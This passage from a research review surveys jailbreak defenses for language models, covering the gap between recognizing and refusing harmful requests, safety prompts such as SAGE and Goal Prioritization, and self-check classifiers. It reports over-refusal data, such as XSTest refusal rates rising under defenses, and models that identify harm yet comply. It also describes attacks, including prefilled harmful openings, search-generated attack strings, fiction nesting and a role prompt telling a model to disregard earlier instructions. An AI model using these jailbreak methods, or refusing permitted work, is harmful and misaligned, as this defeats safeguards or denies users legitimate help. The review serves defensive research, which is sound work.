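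The SDGO results fit this account, since rewarding a model for acting on its own verdicts nearly eliminated the mismatch without new human labels. They do not isolate the conflict as the cause, though, because the same training would also help if the link between recognition and refusal were simply weak. GPT-3.5's failure with the direct question is harder to explain this way, because the checking instruction had removed the conflict and the model still let through almost every human-written jailbreak. Wang and colleagues suggest that the direct question relies more on a model's own ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and therefore suits stronger models.

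### Commitment to the opening words

A second explanation concerns how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a model's output. They compared models with and without this training on 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. At each position in an answer, they measured the difference between the two models' predictions:

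KL = Σ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. Here p(v) is the token's probability under the safety-trained model, and q(v) is its probability under the untuned one. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models' predictions are identical. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterward, so a safety-trained model that had begun a harmful answer continued it much as the untuned model would.

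Changing the opening words of a reply made harmful replies much more or less common. The untuned version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with an apology and a refusal. When they started the safety-trained models' replies with part of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than 50% as that part grew longer. Qi and colleagues point out that people seldom write training examples in which a reply begins with help and then changes to a refusal. Reinforcement learning seldom corrects this omission, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalize.

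A self-check avoids this problem by starting a new reply, in which the verdict can be the first word. Judge-then-answer prompts such as SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement) are designed to get the same benefit within the response that answers the request. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as concentrated in the opening tokens, but it cites the 2024 result for this.

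The opening words of a reply can explain why a model keeps complying, but not whether it still recognizes the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) addresses this by reinserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through a harmful reply and reading the model's hidden states there. Those states separated harmful from harmless material more clearly as the reply grew longer, so the information was available while the model kept writing.

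Reasoning models can write at length about a request before answering, which should help if early commitment to an answer is the whole problem. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), Yin, Leong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a hidden state whether a model would refuse. In reasoning models with poor safety results, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Suppressing a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, brought the ASR of poorly aligned models below 10%. This intervention is better evidence than the classifier alone that the models had lost a refusal they would otherwise have given.

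A model can also commit to complying or refusing much earlier. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that in some distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused. Even a model that explicitly recognizes harm may still comply. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful reasoning, has one category for models that recognize they should refuse and then argue themselves out of it, and another for models that add a warning but supply the harmful information anyway.

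### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The most direct evidence for a third explanation comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, they compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn.

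At each position, the researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They then tested which average a new hidden state h was closer to in direction:

s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, and each μ is an average. A positive score places the request with the refused harmful ones. The two positions gave different results when the model made a mistake. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered mostly fell with the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused fell with the harmless group. At the end of the whole input, both kinds fell with the opposite group, so the score there tracked whether the model was about to refuse.

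This complicates Zheng and colleagues' analysis of safety prompts, which read hidden states only at the end of the input. Some of the separation they found between harmful and harmless questions may instead reflect whether the model would refuse or answer them.

Correlations like these cannot show that the model uses the two signals differently, so Zhao and colleagues also altered the hidden states. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model answered with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request's hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push made the model refuse the request when the question wasn't added. A model can therefore become more inclined to refuse a request without judging it more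 harmful.

The two signals also responded differently to jailbreaks. Search-generated strings and jailbreak templates lowered the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal almost unchanged. In some cases, however, persuasive rewording moved the harmfulness signal itself to the harmless side. A self-check can still use the harmfulness signal when it stays high, but may not have that signal to use after persuasive rewording.

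### When recognition fails too

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, varied how explicitly harmful requests were worded while keeping their intent the same. Less explicit wording made Gemma-4-31B much more likely to comply. It also lowered the model's internal harmfulness signal, which was much lower for requests the model answered than for those it refused.

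Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Among the least explicit requests, the monitors caught those the target model refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as those it answered. One monitor, built from the method of Zhao and colleagues, used the target's own harmfulness signal and caught 66% of the refused requests but only 24% of the answered ones. None of the seven was a self-check that asks the model for a verdict, so the results do not give a value for G. But they suggest that a check may do worst on the prompts that get past the target, so its average performance on harmful prompts may be a poor estimate of its benefit.

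A strong internal signal doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient cases and asked it to identify the urgent ones. It caught only 45% of the 144 hazards, even though a classifier trained on its hidden states would rank a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. The researchers tried to strengthen the signal during generation, but their best method for this model corrected only 24% of the missed hazards.

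The medical triage task already asked the model for a judgment, and the model still left most of the hazards unmentioned. This matters for self-checks because they can use only the verdict that the model writes. However, medical triage differs from jailbreak defense, and a classifier trained on doctors' labels may use information that the model itself does not.

### Differences between subjects and models

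The mismatch also depends on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 140 scenarios in seven subjects, without jailbreaks. One version of each scenario asked the model to identify and analyse a harm, and the other asked for help committing it. The last column below gives the share of model-scenario pairs in which a model clearly identified the harm in the first version and gave substantial help in the second.

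| Subject | Harmful help when asked | Identified the harm and also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labor abuses | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

These percentages are more like *a* than *G*, since they leave out cases where a model refused without identifying the harm. They also don't cleanly measure recognition, because the first version told the model that there was a harm to identify, whereas in a self-check the model has to decide whether there is one.

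Bugaud noticed afterward that the four subjects with the lowest rates all have dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies in the United States. Models may have been trained on more examples of refusal in those subjects, or may react to words that plainly name a crime. The study does not separate these explanations, and it used language models to grade the replies, with no human check. Five closed models gave harmful help far less often, from an average of 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1, but they were tested through a coding product that may have had its own filters.

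Differences between models can be just as large. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied risks to older adults, such as a request for instructions on repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 95.2% of the risky prompts unsafe but replied safely to only 45.0%, a gap of 50.2 points. The gap for GPT-5.1 was 19.6 points.

For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 the difference was negative, at −7.2 and −10.2 points, because they replied safely even more often than they labeled a prompt unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini's difference was −14.2 points because it labeled very few prompts unsafe, only 8.4%, while replying safely to 22.6%. A negative difference can mean either that a self-check is hardly needed or that the model would be a very poor checker. Unlike G, this measure did not require a safe reply to be a refusal. The reply could instead acknowledge the risk and suggest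 a safer way to do the task.

### Why harmless requests matter

A model that labels every request harmful has the largest gap its refusal rate allows, so G, like a true positive rate, means little without the same comparison on harmless prompts. If D₀ is the share of these that the model labels harmful and R₀ is the share it refuses, then:

G₀ = D₀ − R₀

If G₀ is as large as G, the check is mainly stricter than the target, and a safety prompt that makes the target refuse more requests of every kind might have much the same effect. The check is better than the target at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when G is large and G₀ is close to zero.

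Ding and colleagues do not report D₀, so Qwen2.5-72B's perfect score shows only that it flagged every jailbreak. They also asked whether a text contained anything potentially negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal or harmful, a question so broad that a model could reasonably say yes to many legitimate requests.

Wang and colleagues tested 805 harmless prompts. GPT-3.5 flagged 0.8% of them when asked the intent question and refused 2.3% when answering, so G₀ was −1.5 points. GPT-4 flagged 3.2% when asked the direct question and refused 2.7%, so G₀ was 0.5 points. These low flag rates show that the models were not catching jailbreaks just by flagging everything. But the prompts were general instructions, so the results do not measure how the models handle legitimate requests that contain alarming words.

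## Making the model state a verdict before it answers

A judge-then-answer prompt is a self-reminder that also tells the model to write a verdict on the request before answering it in the same response. The verdict makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because no code outside the model enforces it.

Suppose a model labels harmful requests harmful with probability h. It refuses with probability r₁ after that verdict and r₀ after a verdict of "safe". The overall chance of refusal is:

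hr₁ + (1 − h)r₀

Suppose the model judges 90% of harmful requests to be harmful (h), refuses 80% of those (r₁), and refuses 5% of the harmful requests it misses (r₀). It then refuses 72.5% of harmful requests overall. Recognizing every harmful request would raise that to 80%, while using code to block every request the model judges harmful would raise it to 90.5%. A prompt can therefore help by making the verdict more accurate or by making the model more likely to refuse once it has judged a request harmful.

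### Goal Prioritization

An early prompt of this kind came from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*. They argued that training teaches a model to be both helpful and safe, but not which goal comes first when an unfamiliar request puts them in conflict. A self-reminder stresses safety but does not rank the two goals.

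The prompt states that safety outranks helpfulness and gives two worked examples, a full answer to an ordinary question and a refusal of a disguised request for dangerous instructions. Both replies begin with a line of "internal thoughts" on whether answering would break the rule, followed by a "final response". The model must use the same format, and the deployer can hide the thoughts from the user.

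The researchers combined 50 jailbreaks with 20 harmful questions and had a small trained classifier judge the replies. These are some of the attack success rates (ASRs):

| Target model | No defense | Self-reminder | Goal Prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
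| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |

The larger Vicuna was easier to attack without a defense but also easier to protect with one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at following complicated instructions, whether from an attacker or a defender.

Without the written thoughts, ChatGPT's ASR was 10.5%, so the priority rule and the examples account for most of the improvement. The thoughts helped most against jailbreaks that assign the model a single role, where they cut the ASR from 25.0% to 2.5%. They didn't help against requests disguised by encoding or altered spelling. The version without thoughts also used different examples, but that probably matters little, since seven variants of the full prompt averaged an ASR of 4.5%.

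Four handwritten adaptive attacks that tried to reverse the priority raised the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 3.6% to 7.8%. Goal Prioritization also increased over-refusal. Across seven models, the average refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions rose from 23.9% to 36.3%, compared with 51.4% for the self-reminder. GPT-4, however, refused more of these questions with Goal Prioritization (24.0%) than with the self-reminder (20.4%).

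The researchers also built the priority into training by pairing each harmful request with two instructions, one that put safety first and one that put helpfulness first. They trained the model to refuse under the first and comply under the second. Llama-2-13B trained this way had an ASR of 6.6%, compared with 20.3% after ordinary training on refusals. But the model also learns to give harmful answers on instruction, which an attacker might exploit. Leaving out those harmful examples raised the ASR only to 8.0%, so including them added little protection for the risk.

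### Intention Analysis

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, asked for a description of the request instead of a ruling on it. Their method takes two turns of one conversation. In the first, the model states the "essential intention" of the request, with attention to safety, ethics and legality, and does not answer it. In the second, an instruction tells the model to answer with that intention in mind and keep to its security restrictions. In simplified notation:

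R₁ = M(I₁, P′)

R₂ = M(I₁, P′, R₁, I₂)

Here P′ is the jailbreak prompt, I₁ and I₂ are the two instructions, R₁ is the stated intention and R₂ is the reply to the user. The method calls the model twice, but it differs from a self-check because the target still writes R₂ with the whole jailbreak in its context, and no code acts on R₁.

Across eight models, the average attack success rate fell from about 51% to 2%. For Vicuna-7B it fell from 79.0% to 2.85%, while a self-reminder in the system prompt reduced it only to 48.0%. To judge whether attacks succeeded, the researchers used a grading model for one set of human-written jailbreaks and searched for refusal phrases in the other tests. The loss of ordinary helpfulness varied by model. On a test of general instructions, Llama-3-8B's win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, while Llama-2-7B's hardly changed.

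Models sometimes gave harmful replies even after stating the intention. Several models produced an intention statement for nearly every jailbreak, but their rates of harmful replies ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B. The researchers counted an intention as recognized if the first reply began with the required phrase, because they had found that models that began this way went on to describe the intention correctly.

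A further experiment raises doubts about how much the statement's content matters. Zhang, Ding and colleagues replaced the stated intentions with a placeholder or random tokens before the second turn. Protection weakened as they replaced more of the intentions, but the ASR on one set of jailbreaks stayed below 10% even when no correct intention remained. They attribute the remaining protection to the format of the conversation. The second instruction is also a safety reminder placed after the jailbreak, which could explain some of that protection.

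They also tried a one-turn version that uses less compute. It puts everything in one prompt and tells the model it need not explain the intention. On one attack, it worked as well as the two-turn version for Vicuna-13B, with an ASR of about 1%. For the weaker ChatGLM-6B, the ASR was 39.0% with one turn and 6.12% with two, compared with 45.8% without a defense.

*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) retested the one-turn version on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B and found it weak against complex jailbreaks. In one failure, the jailbreak told the model to disregard its earlier instructions and reply only in an assigned role. Those earlier instructions included the one to analyze the intention, so the attack could stop the model from judging the request as well as from refusing it.

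### How SAGE works

SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement) tries to make a model better at judging requests and more likely to refuse those it judges harmful. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, designed it after finding large gaps between the requests models labeled harmful and those they answered safely. They tested 500 prompts from an attack that rewrites harmful requests and hides them in tasks such as completing a table. GPT judged whether the replies were harmful.

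| Model | Labeled the prompt harmful | Replied safely | Labeled it harmful but gave a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% |

The larger Llama model was better than the smaller one at labeling these prompts but worse at replying safely to them. The gap between recognizing a prompt and replying safely to it also depended on the attack. In one attack, which nests the request inside layers of fiction, Llama-3.1-8B recognized 100% of the prompts but replied safely to only 34%.

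SAGE places a fixed text before every request and needs only one call. The text has three working parts:

- **Semantic check.** The model looks for potentially harmful content, explicit or implied, and for instructions that try to bypass ethical guidelines.
- **Task-structure check.** It breaks a nested or complex request into its components and looks for harmful content inside an apparently innocent task.
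- **Response rule.** If it detects any harmful element, it must say that it cannot assist and give a specific reason. If the request is "completely safe", it must help.

SAGE doesn't require the model to write out the two checks. When the model refuses a harmful request, it opens with its verdict, but it can answer a safe request without stating one. Ding, Kuang and colleagues say this keeps SAGE fast. It also means readers can't tell from a normal answer whether the model performed the checks. In this respect, SAGE resembles a detailed reminder more than Goal Prioritization does.

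The researchers report an average defense success rate of 99% across the models they tested. To find out which parts mattered, they removed the checks and the response rule in turn and ran two attacks. The ASRs below count every reply without a refusal phrase as a success:

| Model | No defense | Full SAGE | Without the checks | Without the response rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 84% | 87% |
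| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 28% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 2% | 35% | 15% |

Ding, Kuang and colleagues conclude that a model that recognizes harm does not automatically refuse, so the prompt has to say what the model should do after its verdict. For Gemma, this problem is smaller than the attack success rates suggest. Without the response rule, an attack that hides requests in code had a success rate of 86%, but GPT-4o gave the replies an average harm score of only 1.16 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. Evidently, most of those replies gave little harmful help even though they lacked a stock refusal. Replies to the other attack had an average score of 2.94, so leaving out the rule did matter there.

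### What SAGE's authors found inside the models

Ding, Kuang and colleagues compared hidden states for 100 harmless requests, 100 plain harmful ones and 100 jailbreaks. They took the final layer's state at the last token, reduced it to two dimensions and fitted a line separating the harmless requests from the plain harmful ones. The jailbreaks shifted harmful requests toward the harmless side of the line. When the researchers added an instruction to judge the request's safety, the jailbreaks moved back toward the harmful side.

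This matches what SAGE is supposed to do, but it does not establish that the model was recognizing harm again. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that a model's state at the end of the input can instead reflect that it is about to refuse. Ordinary safety prompts can also shift this state without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

A second analysis measured which words had the most influence on the output. The researchers deleted each token in turn and recorded how much the output changed. They then calculated an overlap ratio:

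AOR = |T₁₅ ∩ T₀| / |T₀|

T₀ is the set of tokens in the original harmful request, and T₁₅ is the set of the 15 most influential tokens in the jailbreak. For Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 0.16 when the model answered and 0.33 when it judged. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.21 to 0.30. Words such as "create" and "summarize" had more influence on answers, and words such as "stealing" had more influence on judgments. Some of this difference comes from the tasks, since a verdict about harm ought to depend on the harmful words.

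### One request under both designs

Suppose a user asks for a chapter of a novel in which a con artist emails a bank's customers to get their passwords. The user wants the chapter to include the full email. The chapter is fiction, but a reader could copy the email and send it.

With a self-reminder, the target receives a general instruction to be responsible, then the request, then the instruction again. It starts its reply immediately. It may refuse, or it may write the chapter and add a warning about fraud, which is arguably responsible. The reminder includes no instruction to consider the email separately from the story.

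A SAGE-style prompt sets out a path to the decision:

1. The semantic check should find that the chapter would contain a message designed to deceive people.
2. The task-structure check should separate the story, which is harmless, from the phishing email, which would work outside it.
3. Under the response rule, one harmful element is enough. The reply should open by saying that the model cannot assist because the chapter requires a usable phishing email.

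The model can still fail at any step. It may treat the email as part of the fiction, or identify the problem and write the chapter anyway. When the prompt works as designed, a genuine novelist gets none of the chapter, because the rule only lets the model refuse or help. A deployer could add a third option, such as writing the scene and describing the email without supplying its text.

### Safety phrases during reasoning

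Reasoning models already write at length before they answer, so a defense can have them use that text to consider whether a request is harmful. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, studied how often a model does this on its own. They gave 100 harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and had GPT-4.1 label each paragraph of its reasoning. Paragraphs questioning whether the request was safe made up about 15% of the reasoning behind safe replies and 4% of the reasoning behind unsafe ones.

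Their method, SafeRemind, inserts such a question while the model is reasoning. To choose the moment, it measures the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every possible token v, and p(v) is its probability. Entropy is low when the model gives most of the probability to a few tokens, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it has committed to a line of reasoning. SafeRemind checks the entropy at the end of each paragraph. The first time the entropy falls below 0.5, SafeRemind adds a fixed passage to the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there.

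The passage contains a question about whether the request is potentially harmful, a list of the kinds of content to refuse, and a warning that adding a disclaimer may not be enough. The researchers included the warning because models sometimes correctly identified harm but still gave a harmful answer with a disclaimer.

They compared SafeRemind with placing the passage at a fixed point every time. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies to harmful requests, and a search for refusal phrases measured over-refusal on XSTest:

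| Where the passage goes | Safe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of safe questions | Correct answers in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always in the prompt | 86% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always in the reasoning | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Always in the answer | 99% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| In the reasoning when entropy is low | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

SafeRemind's main advantage was that it preserved mathematical ability. Always inserting the passage in the reasoning gave more protection than inserting it selectively, and even the selective version refused more than four times as many safe questions as the undefended model. When the model wrote its own safety question for each request, only 68% of replies were safe. Kim and colleagues found that these questions were often ambiguous because the harmful request influenced their wording.

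SafeRemind also did well against four kinds of jailbreak, with 88% to 97% of replies being safe. The researchers built the jailbreaks against the undefended model, so these were not adaptive attacks on SafeRemind.

SafeRemind doesn't change the model's weights, but it requires more than a prompt. The deployer needs to read the model's token probabilities and insert text into its reasoning, and someone who can only send messages to a hosted model usually can't do either.

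Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, had a separate safety model, rather than the target, decide when to intervene. In their system, SafeThink, this model scores each reasoning step. If the score is too low, the system rejects the step and inserts "Wait, think safely" before the target tries again. For R1-Onevision, which reasons about images and text, this cut the ASR on one set of attacks from 69.07% to 5.65%. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. Phrases that prompted the model to think again without mentioning safety did not work well.

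### Strengthening the effect of a reminder

Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guard*, tested how a reasoning model responds to a lightly edited version of the 2023 self-reminder. They measured awareness by words such as "harmful" or "illegal" in the reasoning, and separately counted compliance when the attack failed. With the reminder, Qwen3-14B showed nearly perfect awareness on four difficult test sets, but its compliance was lower.

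In one example, a user asked for a blog post promoting an essential oil as a treatment for serious mental illness. The model reasoned that it should not spread harmful or misleading information, but then considered a compromise and wrote the promotional post.

The keyword measure probably overstates awareness, because the reminder contains the words "harmful" and "misleading" and the model may just be repeating them. The example still shows that a model can write a relevant objection and proceed anyway.

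Self-Guard responds by amplifying the change that the reminder makes inside the model. The researchers recorded the hidden states for a set of harmful requests with and without the reminder, and averaged each group. The difference between the averages gives a safety direction at each layer:

v = μ_with reminder − μ_without reminder

When a user sends a request, Self-Guard adds the reminder and then shifts the resulting hidden state h′ further along the same direction:

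h″ = h′ + λv

The number λ sets the strength of the shift. The researchers chose it, and the layers to change, by testing different settings. For Qwen3-14B, the reminder and the added shift had these effects on the ASR:

| Test set | No defense | Reminder only | Self-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 38.0% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 33.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
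| FORTRESS (security and public-safety risks) | 47.2% | 14.4% | 11.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the reminder. This evidence about reminders on reasoning models is more encouraging and more direct than the *MortalMATH* experiment, which used harmless algebra problems. The extra shift mattered more for the smaller Qwen3-4B, where it lowered the HarmBench ASR from 12.0% to 4.8%. It also slightly worsened the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones on XSTest, lowering the combined score from 0.925 with the reminder alone to 0.893.

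Self-Guard changes the model's computation, so only someone with access to the model's internals can use it. Its settings do not transfer readily between models of different designs or sizes. Zheng, Xu and colleagues also expect it to work less well on a model with little safety awareness, because the direction Self-Guard amplifies comes from the model's own response to the reminder.

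## Self-checks in a separate call: judging the request, judging the reply, repeating the reply

A self-check asks the target model for its judgment in a separate call. Code outside the model puts the request, the reply or both into a new prompt, along with a question about harm:

V = M(Q, x)

Here M is the target model, Q is the checking question, x is the text to judge and V is the verdict. The code sends the user the target's reply if V is "safe" and a fixed refusal if V is "harmful".

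### What a fresh call changes

With a judge-then-answer prompt, a model can correctly label a request harmful and then help with it anyway. A self-check prevents this because code acts on the verdict and the model cannot override it. The remaining risk is a wrong verdict, which the code also enforces.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) includes a prompt that tries to fit an output check into a single response. It tells the model to write a full answer, review it, label it safe or unsafe, and then return either the answer or a safer revision. The model therefore does its review with the jailbreak and a complete harmful answer already in its context, and both make further compliance more likely. The harmful draft is also part of the response, so the deployer still needs code to hide it from the user.

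### Reading the request, the reply or both

*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of the check, which differ in how much computation they need and how much of the attacker's text the judge reads.

| Text the judge reads | Cost | Exposure to the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Lowest: the target never has to answer a blocked request | Direct: the judge reads the whole jailbreak |
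| Reply | Higher: the target writes replies that the code may discard | Indirect: the judge reads only what the target wrote |
| Both | Highest: the judge processes both texts | Direct |

NVIDIA's *Input Rails* gives an example of an input check in NeMo Guardrails, the company's software library, using a small company chatbot that runs on GPT-4o mini. When a user tried to extract the bot's instructions, the check blocked the message after one call of 0.42 seconds, without generating an answer. When a user asked about vacation days, the check took 0.68 seconds and the answer took 0.58. The check also used more tokens than the answer, 165 compared with 96, because its prompt listed the company's rules. The check would be a much smaller part of the total if the reply were long.

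With an output check, the user has to wait until the finished reply has been judged, unless the deployer checks it in pieces. The advantage is that the attacker no longer directly controls what the judge reads. A jailbreak can contain instructions for the judge as well as the target, whereas a reply is usually ordinary prose in which harmful content is easy to see. But an attacker may still be able to make the target copy a chosen string into its reply.

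Some harm is visible only in the request. In *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024) give the example of a user who asks for a fake product review to manipulate a shop's ratings. The reply is an enthusiastic review that could have come from a real customer, so an output check has nothing to flag. They consider this a minor weakness, because the user could have hidden the purpose and got the same text.

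They also work out what a deployer gains by checking both texts separately. Suppose each check catches a share a of the harmful items it could recognize and wrongly flags a share b of harmless ones. Suppose also that a share p of successful attacks produce a reply that looks harmless. An output check alone then catches (1 − p)a of the attacks. If the two checks make independent errors, together they catch:

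(1 − p)(2a − a²) + pa

They wrongly flag 2b − b² of harmless conversations. (The paper has p(1 − a) as the last term of the first formula, but an input check that catches a share a of these attacks would add pa.)

If a is 90%, b is 2% and p is 4 in 520 (the share in Zhang, Zhang and Foerster's data), a second check raises the share of attacks caught from 89% to 99% and false alarms from 2% to 4%. The researchers nevertheless expected little gain on their data. The formula probably overstates the gain here, because two checks by the same weights are likely to miss many of the same attacks.

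### An early test of the yes-or-no question

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested an output check by asking a model whether a text contains harmful content. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies each from GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each model then judged its own replies and the other model's, with the question placed either before or after the text.

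| Judge | Model that wrote the replies | True positive rate, question first | True positive rate, question last | False positive rate, question first | False positive rate, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 38% |

Moving the question to the end of the prompt greatly improved Llama 2's judgments. With the question first, the model flagged even an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues think the question primed it to find harm in whatever came next. The change is easy to make, since it only reorders the prompt, but Llama 2 still flagged more than a third of GPT-3.5's harmless replies.

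The experiment by Phute and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that the check reduces attack success to virtually zero. Its true positive rate of 98% means that the check caught 49 of 50 harmful replies, which is compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%. The researchers also hand-picked explicitly harmful replies for Llama 2, because its jailbroken output often had the right tone without any harmful content. This made the test less likely to include borderline replies, which are harder to judge.

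Llama 2 sometimes did not follow the required answer format, so the researchers sorted the verdicts into yes and no themselves. A deployed check would also need a rule in code for answers that break the format.

A larger test, on about 1,000 replies, was less favorable. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster asked a Llama 2 model of the same size the same kind of question, placed after the text. Instead of a written verdict, they used the difference between the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token, which let them make the check stricter or more lenient. When they set it to catch 90% of the harmful replies, it also flagged 24.8% of the harmless ones.

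### Detecting harm or detecting an attack

Brown and colleagues used a harder set of attacks. They added strings found by computer search to 100 harmful requests, one string per request. These strings look like gibberish and make the target more likely to comply. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained no refusal words and the judge had passed it. Without a check, 95% of attacks succeeded against Vicuna-7B, 89% against Mistral-7B and 45% against Llama-2.

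The check brought all three close to zero, whether the judge read the request, the reply or both. Vicuna's ASR fell from 95% to 0% when it judged either the request or its reply alone, and to 3% when it judged both together. The string made Vicuna answer harmful requests, but Vicuna could still recognize them as harmful, which is another case of the discrimination-generation gap. The search for the string targeted only the answering model, so the result does not cover strings designed to mislead the judge as well.

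Brown and colleagues call their method self-evaluation, but many of their combinations used one model to judge another, such as GPT-4 screening requests sent to Vicuna. These combinations are still informative because they include a comparison between Llama 3 and Llama Guard 2, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 3 to classify unsafe text. Llama 3, with only a prompt to instruct it, flagged all 100 requests that contained attack strings. Judging by its scores, Llama Guard 2 missed between 8 and 11 of them.

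The researchers suggest that the extra training made Llama Guard 2 worse at handling unnatural text. Their figures for the guard model when it read both the request and the reply are inconsistent, so its results from reading the request alone are the safer comparison.

Commercial moderation services did far worse. According to the paper's scores, Microsoft's Azure service flagged 72 of the 100 requests in plain form, but only 3 of the 100 when attack strings were added.

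The tests on harmless requests complicate this result. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 safe requests, such as how to brew coffee or change motor oil, and measured how many each judge flagged. They repeated the test twice, first with a few exclamation marks added, which is where the computer search for an attack string starts, and then with a finished attack string.

| Judge | Harmless request | With exclamation marks | With an attack string |
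|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| Llama-2 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 0% | 88% |

Llama 3 flagged every request with an attack string, including the harmless ones. Its perfect score on the attacks therefore does not show that it recognized the harmful requests, and the same is true of Vicuna and Llama-2. All three may have reacted only to the gibberish in the attack string.

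A deployer might be happy to block such requests anyway, since ordinary users rarely type attack strings. But a jailbreak written as fluent fiction contains no gibberish to detect, and Brown and colleagues tested no such attacks. The judges separated plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones almost perfectly, but the harmless ones included questions about coffee and motor oil, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

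### Asking the model to repeat its reply

A deployer can also run a self-check by asking the model to repeat a reply instead of judging it. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster argue that a yes-or-no question makes poor use of safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but not to label passages of text. They call this mismatch between the training and the task domain shift. In one of their examples, Claude 2.1 would not judge a series of violent threats because it lacked context, but refused to repeat them because they were harmful.

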